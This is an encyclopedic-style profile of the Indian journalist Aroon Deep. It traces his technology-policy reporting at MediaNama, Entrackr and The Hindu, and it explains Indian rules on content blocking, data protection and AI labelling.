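# Aroon Deep, technology policy journalist at The Hindu

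## Who Aroon Deep is and what his beat covers

Aroon Deep is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy for The Hindu, an English-language daily newspaper. He reports on what the government requires of internet platforms, telecom operators and companies that hold personal data, and on what happens when they object. He previously reported for the specialist sites MediaNama and Entrackr. Most of the rules he writes about are obscure, but they affect a very large number of people. India's telecom regulator counted 954 million internet subscribers in August 2024, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom around the world.

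MediaNama is a news site that covers digital policy and the businesses it affects. Deep (2021) published at least ten signed articles there from 10 to 17 September, on subjects including national cybercrime statistics, a state gambling bill, encrypted WhatsApp backups and relief for indebted telecom operators. One article covered the new head of public policy at Snapchat's Indian arm, an appointment of interest mainly to people who lobby, litigate or regulate for a living, which suggests who reads the site. Another reporter's articles at MediaNama, on internet shutdowns and on passenger data in the airport check-in scheme Digi Yatra, have a similar policy focus.

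Entrackr describes its audience as entrepreneurs, startups and technology enthusiasts, who presumably want to know what a new rule will cost them. Deep covered technology policy there, alongside several staff who cover company finances and funding rounds.

The Hindu has a general readership and a much longer history than MediaNama. According to the historian S. Muthiah (2003), six young men founded it in Madras (now Chennai) in 1878 with a borrowed rupee and twelve annas, because British-owned newspapers were campaigning against the first Indian appointed to the Madras High Court. They printed 80 copies. A reporter covering internet regulation for The Hindu has to explain more background than one writing for MediaNama, since many of The Hindu's readers will never have heard of the ministry or statute involved.

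### The ministry and its main law

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, makes policy on information technology, electronics and the internet. A separate Department of Telecommunications licenses the companies that carry internet traffic.

MeitY's main instrument is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's basic law on online activity. Section 79 gives "intermediaries", meaning services that carry other people's words and pictures, a legal protection called safe harbour. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user, but Facebook is not liable as long as it has met certain duties.

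The government sets out many of those duties in the IT Rules, which it issued under the Act in 2021 and has amended since. The Rules apply to social media, messaging and streaming services, and to digital news sites. The largest platforms have extra obligations, such as keeping a physical contact address in India, and the government can extend these to a smaller platform that it considers a material risk to the country's sovereignty or integrity. *Understanding misinformation in India* (2022) argues that the Rules push platforms into actively monitoring their users, and so weaken the safe harbour that platforms had under the 2011 rules. A MeitY minister told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of Parliament, that the government's policies aim for an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet.

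### How the government gets a post removed

On 20 February 2026, the independent journalist Anna M.M. Vetticad posted on X about a protest by the youth wing of the opposition Congress party at an AI summit in New Delhi. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had called the protest a "national shame", and she asked why a democratic protest should be shameful. Three days later, as Sravasti Dasgupta reported, Vetticad wrote that X had emailed her about the post. MeitY had sent the company a blocking order under Section 69A of the IT Act.

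A blocking order makes a platform withhold content from users in India. Section 69A allows such orders on listed grounds, including national security and public order, with some procedural checks. The government must state its reasons and should ordinarily give the author, if it can identify one, at least 48 hours' notice. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, largely because of these checks, according to LiveLaw's *How IT Act Powers Are Killing Online Dissent*. But the government can skip the notice in an emergency. A confidentiality clause also bars any party from disclosing what a Section 69A order contains, so an author may learn that an order exists but never learn the reasons for it. *How India Censors the Web* (2019), a study of website blocking, had to rely partly on leaked copies of orders because of this clause.

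Section 69A, as Parliament added it to the Act in 2008, provides for up to seven years in prison if a platform refuses to comply. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, the government threatened X with legal action, including the arrest of its officials, when the company resisted the mass blocking of accounts during India's farmers' protests.

Police forces and other agencies mostly use a different provision, Section 79(3)(b). One example is a notice that the Cyber Crime Wing in the southern state of Tamil Nadu issued on 8 May 2026, directing the removal or blocking of several posts on X. An activist who campaigns on temple administration and cultural heritage challenged it in the Madras High Court in *Chockalingam v Additional Chief Secy to Govt* (2026). Such notices rely on safe harbour, a platform's legal immunity for what its users post. If the platform leaves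 a post up after an official has told it that the content is unlawful, it loses its immunity for that post, and a court may hold it liable along with the person who wrote it. Refusal is not in itself a crime, but the risk of liability is usually enough to make a company with hundreds of millions of users comply.

The main legal dispute in this area is whether Section 79(3)(b) gives officials any power to order removals. X (2025), in a petition to the Karnataka High Court, alleged that MeitY had told every central ministry and state government, and countless local police officers, that they could issue blocking orders under it, and had supplied templates. In October 2024 the Home Ministry added Sahyog, an online portal through which agencies send their orders to platforms. X asked the court to declare that only Section 69A allows blocking, and to strike down both the portal and the part of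 the IT Rules it rests on. X argues that a clause on when a platform loses its protection cannot also be a power to censor, especially without the notice and reasons that persuaded the Supreme Court to accept Section 69A. The argument for the portal is speed. SFLC.in's *Content Takedown through the Sahyog Portal* explains that the Home Ministry built it so that platforms and authorised agencies could deal with each other in one place and in real time.

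A single judge ruled against X, and the company appealed on 14 November 2025. The law firm AMLEGALS reported that by March 2026 two judges of the same court had asked the central government for its response. X, the only large platform fighting the system in court, also told the court that it had received 29,118 government takedown requests in the first half of 2025 and had complied with more than 91 per cent of them.

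Estimates of how much material the government removes differ widely, partly because they count different things. MeitY told Parliament in December 2023 that it had restricted 7,502 accounts, websites and web addresses that year under Section 69A. The Home Ministry's figure for Section 79(3)(b) was a little over 111,000 pieces of content up to March 2025. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* gives that figure alongside a newer total of 195,000 blocking orders in five months. The Wire's *Bulk Upload of URLs, Speedy FIRs* cites official data showing only about 2,300 orders to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025. One order can list many posts, as the Tamil Nadu notice did, which probably explains much of the gap. It would be rash to infer a trend without knowing whether each figure counts orders or posts.

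Journalists have a direct stake in how online content is taken down. Sahyog's user manual, which the government never published, leaves journalists and other creators out of its definition of "stakeholders" and contains no procedure for independent review before a removal. The Supreme Court Observer reported that Digipub, an association of digital news publishers, joined X's case, arguing that its members lose published work without notice. The News Minute's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* lists posts by The Hindu, Deep's employer, among those taken down on Meta's platforms.

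### Data protection and AI

The same ministry also writes India's data law, which adds to a beat that content rules alone could fill. For years that law consisted of the IT Act and a set of older rules on sensitive data. MeitY administered both, and there was no dedicated regulator, according to the law firm CMS. In 2023 Parliament passed a fuller statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act). It governs how companies and public bodies may collect and use personal data, with penalties of up to about $30 million, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn*.

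The Act did little for ordinary users at first. MeitY did not issue the rules that put it into operation until November 2025, and they take effect in stages. According to DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules*, the duties to tell people about a data breach and to erase data once its purpose has lapsed apply from 13 May 2027. IDR, a development-sector magazine, reports that the rights to withdraw consent and to correct or delete one's data also start in mid-2027.

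One provision of the DPDP Act that took effect at once narrows the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand government records, by allowing officials to withhold most personal information. Indian journalists rely heavily on Right to Information requests, one of which produced the count of 2,300 Sahyog orders. In a statement covered by Newslaundry's *'Cripple RTI, endanger journalism'* (2025), Digipub argued that the new regime also endangers confidential sources because it contains no exemption for journalism.

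AI belongs to the same beat because India has so far regulated it largely through laws written for other purposes. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which draws on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, along with other discussions, reports broad agreement that the country did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being and that existing law could handle many of the risks. It gives the example of a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person. The person who circulates it may be guilty of cheating by impersonation under the IT Act, or of defamation under the criminal code. The platform that hosts it has to meet its duties under Section 79 and the IT Rules to keep safe harbour. In October 2025, MeitY proposed specific rules for deepfakes, under the heading of "synthetically generated information", by amending existing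 rules rather than drafting a new statute (NDTV, 2025).

A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's categories were "being stretched too thin", because a system that generates text or images may be neither an intermediary nor a publisher. If it is neither, it is unclear which duties its maker has.

MeitY shares this work with other bodies. The Home Ministry runs Sahyog, and the central bank and the telecom regulator have begun to weigh in on AI in their own fields. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism; one official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had been behind it. Still, MeitY is the nodal ministry, which leads the government's regulation of technology, and it increasingly addresses separate subjects in a single document. On 10 October 2026 it sent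 Meta an advisory asking the company both to stop its recommendation systems from showing users too narrow a set of narratives and to tighten its checks on content that could incite violence (Business Standard, 2026). To cover the advisory fully, a reporter had to understand both the content rules and the algorithms.

### The evidence for his career

No published biography of Deep is known, so an account of his career has to rest on staff profiles, bylines and public posts.

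Deep's staff profile at Entrackr is a single undated sentence under his first name, probably written by Deep himself. It is good evidence that he covered technology policy there and had earlier covered online censorship, streaming businesses and telecom. It does not include the months he joined and left or the name of his previous employer.

Deep's bylines are more reliable evidence than the profile. The ten at MediaNama prove that he was writing for the site in mid-September 2021 and show which subjects he covered. They do not show when he joined or what his position was. News reports are also a poor guide to their author's opinions, because most of the opinions in them belong to other people. Neither the profile nor these bylines establish his title at The Hindu or when he started there.

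Deep's public posts are the most direct evidence of his own views, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. A post records a reaction at one moment, often to something that is no longer visible, and he may have changed his mind soon after.

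## Earlier reporting at MediaNama and Entrackr, and public posts to 2022

Deep's earliest known article for MediaNama, published on 24 April 2021, drew more attention than any of his other known work there. He and his colleague Aditya Chunduru reported that Twitter (now X) had hidden 52 tweets from users in India at the government's request. Most of the tweets criticised the government's handling of the second wave of COVID-19.

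### The report on 52 tweets

On 22 April 2021, with India's healthcare system collapsing and medical oxygen short, the government ordered Twitter to block more than 50 tweets. The country recorded 346,786 new Covid-19 cases the next day, according to Johns Hopkins University data in BuzzFeed News. Twitter complied with the order, and on 24 April it published the details on Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. These disclosures first caught Deep's attention, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2021), the Harvard research centre behind Lumen.

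Reporters can use the Lumen database to read blocking orders that platforms have filed there, though such orders are normally confidential. MediaNama had already used the database to report that Twitter had withheld the account of Sukhram Singh Yadav, a member of the upper house of Parliament.

Deep and Chunduru described five of the tweets. Revanth Reddy, an opposition member of Parliament, wrote that India was seeing more than 200,000 new cases a day and that its healthcare system was collapsing, and attached a picture of a mass cremation. Moloy Ghatak, a minister in the state of West Bengal, attacked the prime minister for underplaying the pandemic and exporting vaccine doses. The actor Vineet Kumar Singh complained that medicines were hard to get in Varanasi and criticised politicians for holding rallies. Pankaj Jha, a television news editor, contrasted attitudes to a Muslim gathering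 in 2020 with those to the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. The filmmaker Vinod Kapri posted a video of a cremation ground with a sarcastic remark about a promise to build more.

MediaNama paraphrased these tweets and told readers it would not quote them. It gave no reason, though an Indian publisher takes an obvious risk by repeating a post the government has just blocked. The Independent, a British newspaper with less at risk, quoted Ghatak's tweet directly in *Why did Facebook and Twitter remove posts critical of Indian government* and explained that it compared the prime minister, Narendra Modi, to the emperor Nero.

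A Lumen entry is only a company's account of what a government asked for. Singh (2021) noted in the Reuters report *India asks Twitter to take down some tweets* that the agency could not independently confirm the information on Lumen. Deep and Chunduru therefore contacted the people who wrote the tweets. Kapri confirmed that Twitter had notified him and shared his angry reply to the company. Three other users confirmed receiving similar emails, and another had said so publicly. This was probably Pieter Friedrich, who, according to Scroll.in's *On Centre's request, Twitter takes down 52 tweets* (2021), posted Twitter's email on 23 April, the day before their article appeared.

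The first version of the article apparently relied mainly on the Lumen disclosures. At 8:36 that evening, the reporters added details of one user's confirmation, and two days later they added further confirmations.

Twitter replied to MediaNama with a statement of general policy that did not discuss any particular tweet. The company said it removes a post altogether if it breaks Twitter's rules, but may withhold it in a single country if it breaks only that country's law. The 52 tweets had disappeared only for users in India, which implies that Twitter had not found them in breach of its rules. Those rules covered COVID-19 misinformation that was demonstrably false and advanced a harmful narrative.

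MeitY did not answer MediaNama's questions, but an anonymous ministry official told the news agency ANI that the posts were "social media misuse" and that removing them would prevent obstructions in the fight against the pandemic. Deep and Chunduru added these remarks to the article on 26 April and wrote that, judging by the tweets, the description "appears to be false". They also noted that the government had removed only about 100 posts across all platforms and that many of the tweets had little engagement.

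The objection is strong for most of the tweets Deep and Chunduru described, since a complaint about election rallies or missing medicines is not misuse in any ordinary sense. But the ministry's fuller explanation, as The Independent reported it, covered more than 100 posts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and Deep and Chunduru had read only the tweets. The ministry alleged that some posts used old or unrelated images to create panic, some were "communally sensitive", and others spread misinformation about COVID-19 protocols. Jha's comparison of the two religious gatherings is perhaps the closest of their five examples to being "communally sensitive". The allegation about images is harder to judge, because a tweet's text doesn't show whether a photograph of a cremation is old, and the article mentions no attempt to trace the pictures. The ministry's claim was just as hard to check, because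 it did not immediately say which posts it meant. Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty Tech, the technology arm of Amnesty International, called the ministry's language "vague and ambiguous".

The article's only correction, made at 9:09 on the first evening, fixed one misidentification of Kapri's profession and left the main claim unchanged.

Other outlets quickly picked up the story. BuzzFeed News, The Independent and GigaLaw's *Twitter Removes Tweets Critical of Indian Government's Pandemic Response* all credited MediaNama with reporting it first, and Scroll.in based most of its article on MediaNama's. Engadget's *India orders Twitter to pull tweets criticizing its COVID-19 response* credited both MediaNama and the American site TechCrunch, which had reported that Twitter was not the only platform affected. Gizmodo recounted that Indian officials confirmed to the New York Times on the Sunday that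 they had ordered Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to take down about 100 posts. By Monday the story had reached the White House, whose press secretary said the request "certainly wouldn't be aligned with our view of freedom of speech".

The Berkman Klein Center wrote that almost every leading national and international news organisation had quoted MediaNama's story. This overstates how widely it was quoted, since Singh credited only TechCrunch and the German broadcaster DW cited Lumen without mentioning MediaNama.

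The outlets also reported different numbers of tweets. Singh found 21 in a request dated 23 April, and DW reported more than 20, while BuzzFeed News reported more than 50 in an order from the day before. Deep and Chunduru referred to "orders" in the plural, so 52 is probably the total from several requests, only one of which Reuters counted.

### What he covered in September 2021

Deep's author archive at MediaNama shows his daily work better than the 52-tweet report, which was not typical. He published twenty articles there between 2 and 17 September (Deep, 2021), and the table sorts them by main subject. Some could go in more than one row. For example, an article on Amazon's cloud business concerned both a large technology company and the Pegasus spyware.

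| Subject | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and other technology companies | 6 | An Australian ruling that made news publishers liable in an intermediary case |
| Telecom | 4 | Whether satellite broadband such as Starlink would come to India |
| IT Rules | 3 | The government's defence of the Rules in the Madras High Court |
| Payments | 3 | A central bank rule that spares shoppers from retyping card numbers |
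| Online gaming and gambling | 2 | MeitY's view that it has no power to regulate betting sites |
| Cybercrime and surveillance | 2 | An American ban on an app for secretly tracking people |

Three of the four telecom articles were about satellites, and five of the twenty articles were mainly about events outside India. No subject dominates. The twenty articles appeared in sixteen days, and a reporter working at that pace mostly has to cover whatever news comes up that day.

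Deep kept covering the dispute over the IT Rules. On 6 September he explained how the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which handles the parts of the Rules on news and streaming, had answered the petitioners' arguments in an affidavit. On 14 September he wrote about the three industry associations that would regulate digital news sites and streaming services under the Rules. On 17 September he reported that the Madras High Court had temporarily suspended parts of the Rules after finding substance in the petitioner's arguments about press freedom.

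His report on MeitY and betting also came from an affidavit. Along with the Lumen disclosures, this suggests he was comfortable working from documents, which is useful on a beat where the ministry often does not reply.

### Dating the two jobs

Deep was writing for MediaNama by April 2021 and may have started much earlier. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, cites an "Exclusive" by him in the same footnote as a MediaNama article from March 2020, but this is weak evidence of when he wrote it.

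Deep's regular bylines at MediaNama probably ended around the end of September 2021. This date is an inference from an April 2024 copy of his MediaNama archive, which lists articles from newest to oldest, ten to a page. The articles from 10 to 17 September 2021 are on the second page, so he published at most about ten more under his own name. At his September pace, those would have taken roughly eight days, but he could have spread them over several months and stopped later.

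Deep's name next appears at Entrackr, where signed articles confirm that he was the "Aroon" of the staff profile. The earliest known one, from 25 January 2022, covered draft Delhi government rules that would require aggregators, such as ride-hailing apps, to register and adopt electric vehicles. The previous article in Entrackr's policy list is from 25 November 2021, and it and all the earlier ones are by another reporter, Soumyarendra Barik. Deep probably took over the policy beat from Barik between those dates. Barik had also worked for MediaNama, where he wrote the March 2020 article that the Centre for Internet and Society cites.

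If both inferences are right, Deep had few or no bylines at either site for two to four months. There is no public explanation for the gap.

Deep's latest known article for Entrackr is from 21 December 2022. Another Entrackr reporter, Kul Bhushan, covered a dispute over gaming rules on 6 February 2023 and plans to replace the IT Act that March. Both were natural subjects for the site's policy reporter, which suggests that Deep left around the turn of the year. The evidence for when he left is weaker than for when he arrived, since a small newsroom may give a policy story to anyone who is free. By March 2026, Entrackr's staff page no longer listed him.

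### Policy reporting for startups

Entrackr's policy section covers the regulation of internet businesses, including competition, free speech, surveillance and privacy. Deep's known articles there are fewer and more spread out than those at MediaNama, so it is harder to tell from them how he divided his time. On 6 June 2022 he reported that large technology companies had asked MeitY to pause a cybersecurity directive. On 5 September he wrote that the ministry had summoned Wikipedia officials after someone vandalised a cricketer's page, which raised the question of how far a site is responsible for what its users write.

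Two of the articles continued work he had begun at MediaNama. In September 2021 he had written about the associations that were to regulate streaming services. Almost exactly a year later, he reported that the appeal body for Netflix and Prime Video had dismissed every complaint it received. That is an unimpressive record for a system meant to protect viewers, but it proves little unless we know how many complaints there were and whether they had any merit.

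The December 2022 article was again about telecom. The Department of Telecommunications had refused to release the comments it received on a telecom bill, saying they would form part of a note to the cabinet. Companies and civil society groups use such comments to tell the government what they want changed. If the comments stay secret, the public cannot work out whose requests ended up in the law. The secrecy was also a practical problem for Entrackr's readers, some of whom would want to know what their larger competitors had asked for.

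### Public posts

Deep's known Twitter posts from this period survive as copies on a site that republishes other people's posts. The copies are weaker evidence than the originals because they can omit the thread or link that gives a post its meaning. One post, from April 2022, links to Entrackr. Its date is consistent with those of his signed articles there, but it reveals no opinion about policy.

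In another post, from October 2022, Deep reacted to a story in The Wire, an Indian news site, which alleged that Meta let a senior official of the ruling party have Instagram posts taken down without the usual review. Meta denied this and said that the documents behind the story were fabricated. The Wire retracted its reporting before the end of the month and apologised to its readers. Because Deep was responding to claims that were later retracted, the post is poor evidence of his settled view of either Meta or the government.

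In the clearest judgement known from these years, Deep and Chunduru reported that an official's account of the blocked tweets appeared to be false. This joint statement about one set of tweets shows that Deep was willing to contradict the ministry in print when he had the documents, but it does not show what he thought the law on blocking should be.

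## Reporting at The Hindu on internet rules, data protection and AI

Deep's earliest known article for The Hindu is from 28 February 2023, about ten weeks after his last known one for Entrackr, though he may have started there earlier. No known source gives his job title or start date at The Hindu.

Two of Deep's articles for The Hindu are confirmed, though he has presumably written many more. Both date from early 2023 and are known from later citations. Judging by their headlines, they are news reports about the IT Rules, which he had covered at MediaNama.

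### Two articles on the IT Rules

The February article reported that the government had opened a portal for complaints against social media platforms' decisions. If Instagram deletes a user's post, or refuses to delete an abusive one, the user first complains to the company. MeitY amended the IT Rules in October 2022 to let users who are unhappy with the company's answer appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. It set up three of these committees in January 2023, and users file their appeals through the portal.

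At Entrackr, Deep had covered an industry-run appeal body for streaming services. The government, by contrast, appoints the members of the Grievance Appellate Committees. They give users, such as those who have lost an account, a cheaper remedy than going to court. The drawback is that a government that already orders platforms to remove posts also chooses who hears appeals about political speech.

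The second article, on 6 April 2023, covered a more controversial amendment, which MeitY issued the same day. Its headline, as cited, was "Online Platforms Must Take down PIB-Flagged 'Fake News'". The PIB is the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity arm. The amendment allowed a government fact-checking unit to label online claims about the central government's business false or misleading. A platform that knowingly left such a claim up risked losing safe harbour for it.

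"Must" is therefore slightly too strong. The headline was also premature, because the government did not designate the PIB's unit for this task until March 2024. But Deep may not have written the headline, since reporters often don't write their own.

The comedian Kunal Kamra, who often mocks the government, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court within days. The Supreme Court suspended the PIB unit's designation in March 2024, a day after the government announced it, and the Bombay High Court struck down the amendment that September.

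### The AI labelling rules

There are no known signed articles by Deep on AI or on the data protection rules of November 2025, and no known interview, panel or essay in which he gives his own views on AI. The Hindu covered AI regulation, which became a much bigger part of the technology policy beat in 2025 and 2026. LexisNexis has an unsigned copy of what appears to be an explainer from the paper, *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), but without a byline it cannot be attributed to Deep.

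The explainer describes the final version of the deepfake rules that MeitY proposed in October 2025. The draft covered any audio or visual content made or modified with AI. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, it would have required a label over at least 10 per cent of an image, or a disclaimer during the first 10 per cent of an audio clip.

MeitY issued the final rules in February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. They drop the 10 per cent requirement, so labels need only be clear and prominent. They also exempt photographs that a phone's camera app retouches automatically, and special effects in films. Without the first exemption, a large share of ordinary photographs might have needed a label. Some material is illegal even with a label, including forged documents and deepfakes that falsely represent a real person.

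Platforms with more than five million users must ask people to declare AI-generated content and run a technical check before publishing it. The check works only if platforms can recognise such content. A senior MeitY official argued that the large ones already have sophisticated detection tools and that the rules only require them to do what they do now. As a fallback, some AI companies and platforms attach invisible labels that other platforms can read, using a shared standard called C2PA. The labels help only if the software that made the image added one and nobody has removed it.

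Under the amendment, platforms also have three hours to take down content when the authorities request it (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), down from up to 36 hours. According to LexisNexis, the new limit covers all content, whether or not it was made with AI, so it may affect more people than the labelling rules do. Platforms also have to answer most other user complaints within one week instead of two.

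MeitY shortened the time limits because a harmful post could do a lot of damage within the old ones. This is a reasonable concern about a fake nude image, which can spread widely in an afternoon. But the same deadline applies to a police notice about a political post, and three hours is very little time for a company to decide whether a notice is lawful. Most companies will probably remove the post first and check the notice later or not at all.

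### From guidelines to a possible AI law

MeitY took a lighter approach to AI in general. On 5 November 2025 it released the India AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a data scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had drafted. LexisNexis' copy of The Hindu's report on them, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), is unsigned, and its author is likewise unknown.

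The "hands-off" in the headline is a fair summary of what the officials said. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". A draft published that January had focused on reducing the risks of AI. The final version put more emphasis on promoting innovation, though it also recommended new institutions, risk frameworks suited to India and greater transparency from companies. It left new laws for the longer term, and S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said there were no immediate plans for any. Tech Policy Press' *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing* criticised the approach as largely industry self-regulation.

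Krishnan had changed his position by July 2026. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), he said that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that it was probably time to look at separate legislation. He would not say when a law might appear. The government had meanwhile proposed stricter labelling, with labels that stay visible as long as AI-generated content is on screen.

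On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would focus on AI safety and the danger of deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
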